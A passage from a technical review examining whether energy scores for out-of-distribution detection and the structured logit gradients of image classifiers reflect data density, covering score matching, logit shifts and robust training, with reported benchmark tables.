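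They tested the largest probability and the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six sets of unfamiliar images. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the largest probability also accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 33.0% for the energy score. The two differed little in AUROC, a threshold-free measure of the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, with 90.9% for the largest probability and 91.9% for the energy score.

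Liu and colleagues conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs", and Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeat this in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*. The proof concerns the classifier's implicit density and doesn't connect it to the data, and a common shift can break any connection that exists. Adding $-2A(x)$ to every logit turns the log-sum-exp from $A(x)$ into $-A(x)$, which would reverse every ranking and take the AUROC from 91.9% to 8.1%. The detector based on the largest probability would still score 90.9%. Burapacheep and Li, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper with Liu, make the same objection with a formal proof in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024).

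Liu and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy lowers the energy of training data. One can check this by supposing that a training step moves the logits of one example directly. Logit $i$ changes by $\eta(t_i - p_i)$, where $t$ is the target and $\eta$ the step size, and the log-sum-exp changes by

$$\eta \Big(p_y - \sum_i p_i^2\Big).$$

This is never negative when the true class $y$ already has the largest probability, so the energy of correctly classified examples falls. But the changes to the logits sum to zero, so the mean logit stays the same and the energy falls only because the logits spread apart.

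The log-sum-exp can therefore be split in a way that helps to explain the detector's success:

$$A(x) = \bar f(x) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_j \log p_j(x).$$

The mean logit $\bar f$ contains the common shift, and the predictions determine the other term. That term is smallest when all classes are equally probable and grows as the prediction becomes more peaked. Unlike the largest probability, it keeps growing near certainty. In the three-class model at $(1, 1)$, the two terms are 1 and 1.408, which sum to 2.408. If $\bar f$ is about the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the energy score ranks inputs by how peaked their predictions are, and we don't need a density to explain why it works.

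There is some evidence for that condition in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) report that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar mean logits, but familiar ones have a higher maximum and lower values elsewhere. Their illustration uses CLIP, so it may not carry over to every ordinary classifier. They propose scoring inputs by the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others, and report better detection than with the energy score, both on CLIP and on classifiers trained from scratch. They explain that softmax discards the absolute size of the logits, but their gap discards it too and can be computed from the full list of probabilities. A detector that keeps only the largest probability loses the information needed to compute the gap.

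Comparisons with trained densities are also evidence against the density explanation. The table gives AUROC values reported by Liu and colleagues and by Grathwohl and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images are house numbers (SVHN), objects from other classes (CIFAR-100) and celebrity faces (CelebA). Glow is a generative model that computes exact densities.

| Model | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
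|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | log-density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM | log-density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM | largest probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier | energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Classifier fine-tuned on outliers | energy | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The ordinary classifier's energy beats JEM's log-density on all three sets, although JEM computes the same quantity and is trained to make it fit the data. If energy scores worked because they approximate the density of the data, JEM should have done better. Glow gives house numbers a higher density than the images it was trained on, so a good density model is not necessarily a good detector.

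Later assessments are mixed. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Burapacheep and Li found that the energy score failed to flag 38.4% of clearly different images, compared with 51.5% for the largest probability. The energy score did worse on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar classes that resemble ImageNet's, where it missed 60.6% compared with 56.9%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) finds that the largest probability works best for ResNet-50d, the energy for MobileNetV3 and the largest logit for Swin Transformer. This dependence on architecture may be partly because the energy and the largest logit both contain the common shift.

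Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach. They argue that scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, and that a classifier of cars and trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence. *CORE* (2026) describes the same problem. This objection would hold even if training fixed the common shift, because it concerns the part of the score that the predictions determine.

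Some newer methods try to repair the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy. This removes constant offsets but not shifts that vary from input to input. Burapacheep and Li instead train a network whose final features and class vectors all have length 1. This rules out most shifts shared by all classes, because adding the same vector to every class vector would usually change their lengths. Their score let through 15.3% of the clearly different ImageNet images and 48.2% of NINCO. They prove that it equals the log-density of the features up to a constant, provided that the features of each class follow a particular bell-shaped distribution on the sphere. Cross-entropy training doesn't test that assumption, and the density is over features rather than images.

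Liu and colleagues' own second method, the last row of the table, settles the shift by training it. They fine-tuned the classifier with a penalty on familiar images whose energy is above a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and on images from a large outlier collection whose energy is below a margin $m_{\text{out}}$. On CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar images let through fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, and the classification error did not rise. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution has the same class probabilities as an ordinary classifier, and an energy of

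$$E(x) = m_{\text{out}} - (m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})\, p(\text{in} \mid x),$$

where $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes from the training data and not from the outliers. The common shift then works as a separate detector that has no effect on the predictions. A logit saliency map of such a network would mix the reasons for the label with the reasons for accepting the image. The split into $\log p_i$ and $A$ separates them, and each part can have its own map.

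## Why logit gradients of trained image classifiers look structured

The logit gradient of an ordinary image classifier often shows a rough outline of the object in the photograph, although another network with the same probabilities could have a logit gradient that looks like noise. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the outlines appear because training happens to give each class an implicit density close to the true density of its images, so that the logit gradient points towards more typical images of the class.

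The outlines are less dependable than the puzzle implies. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests on four image-classification benchmarks whether large entries in a logit gradient mark the pixels that matter to the task. The results suggest that networks trained in the usual way "may grossly violate" this assumption.

### The density-alignment hypothesis

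When one reads logits as negative energies, the gradient of logit $i$ is the score of the model's density for class $i$. The hypothesis is that this score is close to the true one:

$$\nabla f_i(x) \approx \nabla \log p_{\text{data}}(x \mid i).$$

Nobody knows the true density of photographs of dogs, so this explanation is hard to check directly. In a talk on their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed testing it by changing how the classifier is trained. Gradient maps should become more interpretable when training improves the alignment and less interpretable when training worsens it.

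In principle, a common shift could produce perfect alignment without changing any prediction. A shift can give a classifier any density of inputs, including the true one. If the classifier's probabilities are also exactly right, each logit gradient is then the true score for its class. Srinivas and Fleuret, however, trained new networks with an extra penalty on the logits, rather than changing only the shift.

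### Score matching

Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, fits a density model by matching its score to that of the data. It minimises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\, \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \nabla \log p_\theta(x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{data}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's density. The normalising constant disappears from the gradients, but the formula still contains the unknown score of the data.

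Expanding the square isolates the unknown score in one term that depends on the model, $-\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta \cdot \nabla \log p_{\text{data}}]$. Since $p_{\text{data}} \nabla \log p_{\text{data}} = \nabla p_{\text{data}}$, this term equals $-\int \nabla \log p_\theta \cdot \nabla p_{\text{data}}\, dx$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the data's density to the model's, provided that the data's density vanishes at the edges:

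$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla \log p_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right] + \text{const}.$$

Here $\nabla^2$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input coordinate. The formula can now be estimated from data samples alone. The trace term favors log-densities that curve downwards around real examples, and the second term favors small gradients there.

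A one-dimensional case shows how the two terms balance. Let the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$, and let the model's log-density be $-ax^2/2$ plus a constant. Its slope is $-ax$ and its second derivative is $-a$, so the objective is $-a + a^2 v/2$. The minimum is at $a = 1/v$, where the model's distribution matches the data's.

For a classifier, Srinivas and Fleuret put the logit $f_i$ of the labelled class in place of $\log p_\theta$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so the exact trace needs 3,072 second derivatives. Hutchinson's estimator replaces the trace with the average of $v^\top \nabla^2 f_i\, v$ over random vectors $v$, but each random vector costs two backward passes. Their cheaper version uses the Taylor expansion

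$$f_i(x + v) \approx f_i(x) + \nabla f_i \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2} v^\top \nabla^2 f_i\, v.$$

If the entries of $v$ have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the middle term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\operatorname{trace}(\nabla^2 f_i) \approx h(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_v\big[f_i(x+v) - f_i(x)\big].$$

This takes one extra forward pass and no backward pass, but the estimate is noisy because the middle term vanishes only on average. In the three-class model, the logit $2x_1$ has a Hessian trace of exactly 0, but a single estimate of it with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a standard deviation of 40. The middle term adds a variance of $4\lVert \nabla f_i \rVert^2/\sigma^2$ per sample, which is smaller when the gradient is shorter.

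Score matching is also unstable with a finite training set. The model can place a narrow spike of density on every training image, and the trace then falls towards minus infinity. In the one-dimensional case, a single data point has $v = 0$, and the objective $-a$ decreases forever as $a$ grows. Adding noise to the inputs, the usual remedy, did not help here. Srinivas and Fleuret instead added a small multiple of $h^2$, which gives the full loss shown on their poster:

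$$\ell + \lambda\left(h + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla f_i \rVert^2 + \mu h^2\right), \qquad \lambda = 10^{-3},\ \mu = 10^{-4}.$$

With this $\mu$, the sum $h + \mu h^2$ is smallest at $h = -5{,}000$, so minimising it does not push the trace any lower. The stabiliser probably also penalises long gradients, because the average square of a noisy estimate includes its variance, which here grows with the gradient's length.

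### Four networks trained on CIFAR-100

Four versions of ResNet-18 were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. All four used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. The first had no penalty, and the second used score matching. The third used anti-score-matching, which increased the Hessian trace until it reached 1,000, a change that should worsen the density. The fourth penalised only $\lVert \nabla f_i \rVert^2$, with no trace term.

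To compare the densities, Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise $\eta$ to real images and computed the ratio $e^{f_i(x+\eta) - f_i(x)}$. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Anti-score-matching made this worse, while the other two penalties made the network robust to more noise. The ordinary network's result is some evidence against the hypothesis, since a density like that of real photographs would fall steeply with added noise.

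They then started from random images, climbed the gradient of a class's logit, and asked an independently trained classifier to label the results. The share that it assigned to the intended class is the sample score:

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Sample score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |
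| Score matching, best of 20 settings | 75.37 | 85.64 |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were smoother. The last row comes from a search over $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and its lead over the gradient-norm penalty is weak evidence that its method is better. Seven of the 20 settings scored below the ordinary network, and changing $\mu$ tenfold could move the score from 40.72 to 73.39. Srinivas and Fleuret report no such search for the gradient-norm penalty.

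### Class images as samples from the density

Srinivas and Fleuret produced these images by gradient ascent on a logit, much as Simonyan and colleagues did to visualise a class. This technique, called activation maximisation, is equivalent to Langevin sampling without the noise. Later methods, such as DeepDream, add preferences for natural-looking images and shift the image randomly between steps, which Srinivas and Fleuret interpret as biased sampling. They conclude that such images may reveal little about how the classifier discriminates between classes.

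In the three-class model with inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the original logit for class 1 is largest wherever $x_1 = 1$. Adding $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ to every logit moves this maximum to wherever $x_2 = 1$. The probability of class 1 is largest at $(1, 0)$ both before and after the shift.

Climbing a shift-invariant target, such as the log-probability of a class, also has problems. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random static and climbed the log-probability of a class until the network gave it a probability above 0.9. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of a class varied in about 10. Some of this variation must come from the starting images, which already vary in every direction. Still,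 static was apparently never far from an image that the network labelled with confidence, so the predictive part of a logit does little to move the images towards photographs. The density part would have to do that, but the noisy samples from the ordinary ResNet-18 suggest that it didn't.

### Borrowed gradients explain better

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the maps by replacing the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's mean pixel value and measuring accuracy. When they chose the pixels using each network's own gradients, the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most accuracy and the anti-score-matched network kept the least.

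They then controlled for differences in robustness by showing every damaged image to the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified expendable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

Srinivas and Fleuret count this as support for the hypothesis, and it fits the idea that these gradients follow the data more closely. But it also raises doubts about the test, because a map computed from one network contains no information about the peculiarities of another. Such a map can only score well by locating what any competent classifier would use, such as the object. The score therefore depends more on finding the object than on explaining the particular network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise people who must use logit gradients to take them from score-matched or gradient-penalised networks, but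 the resulting explanation describes the substitute network rather than the original.

### Varying the density alone

All three penalties changed the predictions as well as the density. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the gradient-norm penalty, 3.1 with anti-score-matching and 5.8 with score matching. Since $\nabla f_i = \nabla \log p_i + \nabla A$, a clearer logit map could come from either term. The penalties may have made the probabilities smoother, which would have improved the maps for reasons unrelated to any density.

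The success of the gradient-norm penalty supports the same conclusion. The penalty lacks the trace term that makes score matching a method of fitting a density, and minimising it alone would produce a flat density. Srinivas and Fleuret infer that the penalised network models the density without being trained to do so, and leave the reason open. A simpler explanation is that smaller gradients make images and maps less noisy.

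An experiment that isolates the density would hold the probabilities fixed:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and freeze its weights.
2. Add the output $g(x)$ of a second network to every logit.
3. Train only the second network, with the score-matching objective in one copy and the anti-score-matching objective in another.
4. Compare the logit maps of the two copies with those of the original.

Every copy would have the same accuracy and the same log-probability maps, so any difference between the logit maps would come from $g$. If a better density makes the maps clearer, the first copy's logit maps should have sharper outlines than the original classifier's, and the second copy's should have noisier outlines. Neither the original paper nor the later studies below include this test.

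A positive result would show that density alignment *can* produce structured maps, which is unsurprising, since a suitable $g$ can produce any picture. To find out why existing networks have structured maps, one should look at their centred-logit maps. If the object's outline still appears in them, the predictions determine it, and the arbitrariness of logit gradients is largely no longer a puzzle for that network. We would still need to explain why the gradients of differences between classes trace objects, but the reason may simply be that the object distinguishes the classes. Wang and Wang's maps for the logit and the mean contrast are nearly identical, which suggests that the outline would still appear in their networks' centred-logit maps.

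### Could ordinary training align the density?

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest one possible mechanism for ordinary networks, a hidden gradient penalty in stochastic gradient descent. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that the finite steps of gradient descent act like a penalty on large gradients of the loss with respect to the weights. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) extends this to gradients with respect to the inputs. The two kinds of gradient are mathematically related in a neural network, so penalizing one also penalizes the other. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) gives conditions for this and predicts that larger learning rates and smaller batches strengthen the effect.

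This mechanism cannot act directly on the common shift. Adding a function $g$ to every logit changes neither the cross-entropy nor the gradient descent steps, so it cannot change a hidden penalty that comes from those steps. The penalty can make a network's features smoother, and therefore the mean logit smoother, but it is no lower for a shift that matches the density of photographs than for one that doesn't.

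In a related argument about curvature, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that larger learning rates lead stochastic gradient descent to solutions that curve less with respect to the input. The result covers training close to convergence, but not adaptive optimisers such as Adam. They differentiate log-probabilities, so the result concerns the part of the gradient that the predictions determine.

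### Robust networks and the score of the data

Networks trained to be robust to small changes in their inputs have much clearer gradient maps than ordinary ones. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this through the data manifold, the curved surface in pixel space on which natural images are thought to lie. Any perturbation of an image has a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. For small random noise, the perpendicular part's share of the network's squared response equals the perpendicular share of the squared gradient. A network that does not respond to perpendicular changes therefore has a gradient along the surface, and its map looks like a change from one natural image to another.

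*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) connects these two ideas. If images are spread evenly around such a surface, a logit gradient that matches the true score also lies along the surface. A gradient can lie along the surface without matching the score, so density alignment is the stronger claim.

The 2023 paper's theory differs from density alignment in another way. Its ideal is the Bayes classifier, which knows the true class probabilities and whose log-probability gradient is

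$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

If the background of a photograph is unrelated to the class, it contributes the same vector to every class's score. The subtraction removes this vector, just as it removes a common shift, so the gradient covers only the pixels that distinguish the classes. The two accounts therefore predict different maps, because a logit gradient that matched the true score of "cat" would still contain the background, which affects how typical the whole photograph is.

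To test their account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of gradient-norm penalty, random noise or adversarial training, using ten random seeds. They estimated the surface at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compressed each image to 128 numbers. They took the score of the data at noise level 0.5 from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns scores at different noise levels. They compared gradients with scores using LPIPS, which measures how similarly another network, AlexNet, responds to two pictures.

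With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise perpendicular to the surface than to noise of the same size along it. If the response is roughly linear, less than about 4% of the squared gradient lay in the 128 of 3,072 directions estimated to lie along the surface. This counts against the idea that ordinary training aligns the density. As robust training increased, sensitivity to perpendicular noise fell, while sensitivity along the surface at first stayed about constant. Similarity to the data's score rose, peaked at an intermediate level of robust training and then declined. Past the peak, the networks also became less sensitive to changes along the surface, and their accuracy dropped steeply.

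Networks trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels showed the same rise and fall when the diffusion model's noise level was 1.2. A smaller experiment placed the letter A above or below each handwritten digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

The theorem about Bayes classifiers concerns log-probabilities, but the comparison with the diffusion model used logits. For the main CIFAR-10 result, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score for images of all classes together. The implicit density's score is $\sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$, which weights each class's gradient by its probability. The unweighted sum is ten times the gradient of the mean logit, so it contains only the part of the logit gradients that changes when the same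 function of the input is added to every logit. Subtracting the mean logit from every logit would make the sum zero for every image without changing any prediction.

The CIFAR-10 result is therefore the closest thing to direct evidence for density alignment, at least in robust networks, because the undetermined part of the logits resembled the score of the data. A second comparison, between the logit gradient of the predicted class and a class-conditional diffusion model, showed the same pattern. However, LPIPS similarity is a loose standard, and the networks' predictions changed along with their robustness here too.

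### Later tests and a rival account

Srinivas and Fleuret had conjectured that score matching and adversarial training have similar effects. The energies that Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured on CIFAR-10 suggest that density training and adversarial training do different things. They compared the energy of each image with that of a maliciously altered copy:

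| Training | Mean energy gap | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06 |
| Joint energy-based (JEM) | 5.93 | 7.28 |
| Adversarial | 1.46 | 55.08 |

Adversarial training brought the energies of real and altered images together, and JEM did the same for real and generated images. Adding the same function of the input to every logit could change any of these gaps without changing the predictions, so the gaps are properties of the particular networks and cannot be determined from their predictions.

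Other work confirms the link between robustness and orderly gradients but doesn't settle its cause. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) trained classifiers to have gradients that look right to people, and found that this made the classifiers more robust (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*). *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports that on photographs of faces, a robust classifier's gradients were stable enough to steer a diffusion model, while an ordinary classifier's were not.

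*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) proposes penalising only the density part, the gradient of the density of inputs regardless of class. A flexible enough network could satisfy this penalty by subtracting $A$ from every logit, without becoming any more robust.

The newest account, by Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, relies on adversarial training rather than a density. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest change in a function $f$ is about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. Training against such attacks therefore penalises that sum, which favours gradients with many entries at or near zero. For two-class networks with one hidden layer, they prove a version of this in the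 limit where the numbers of examples and neurons grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In that limit, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible error, one that best balances small gradients and low complexity.

The experiments used deeper networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training against attacks that could change each pixel by even a small amount gave sparser gradients with a much smaller sum of absolute values, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. As the theory predicts, training against attacks limited by Euclidean length instead of per pixel did not increase sparsity on one standard measure.

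The theorem covers a network with a single output, so there is no shift common to several logits. Its extension to many classes is unproved, and Lunk and colleagues describe two forms it might take. The first penalises the gradient of each class's output, which a common shift changes. The second, which they expect for standard adversarial training, penalises the gradient of the loss. With cross-entropy, a common shift leaves that gradient unchanged. Adversarial training would then make loss gradients sparse, but logit maps would be sparse only in networks whose mean logit has a small or sparse gradient.
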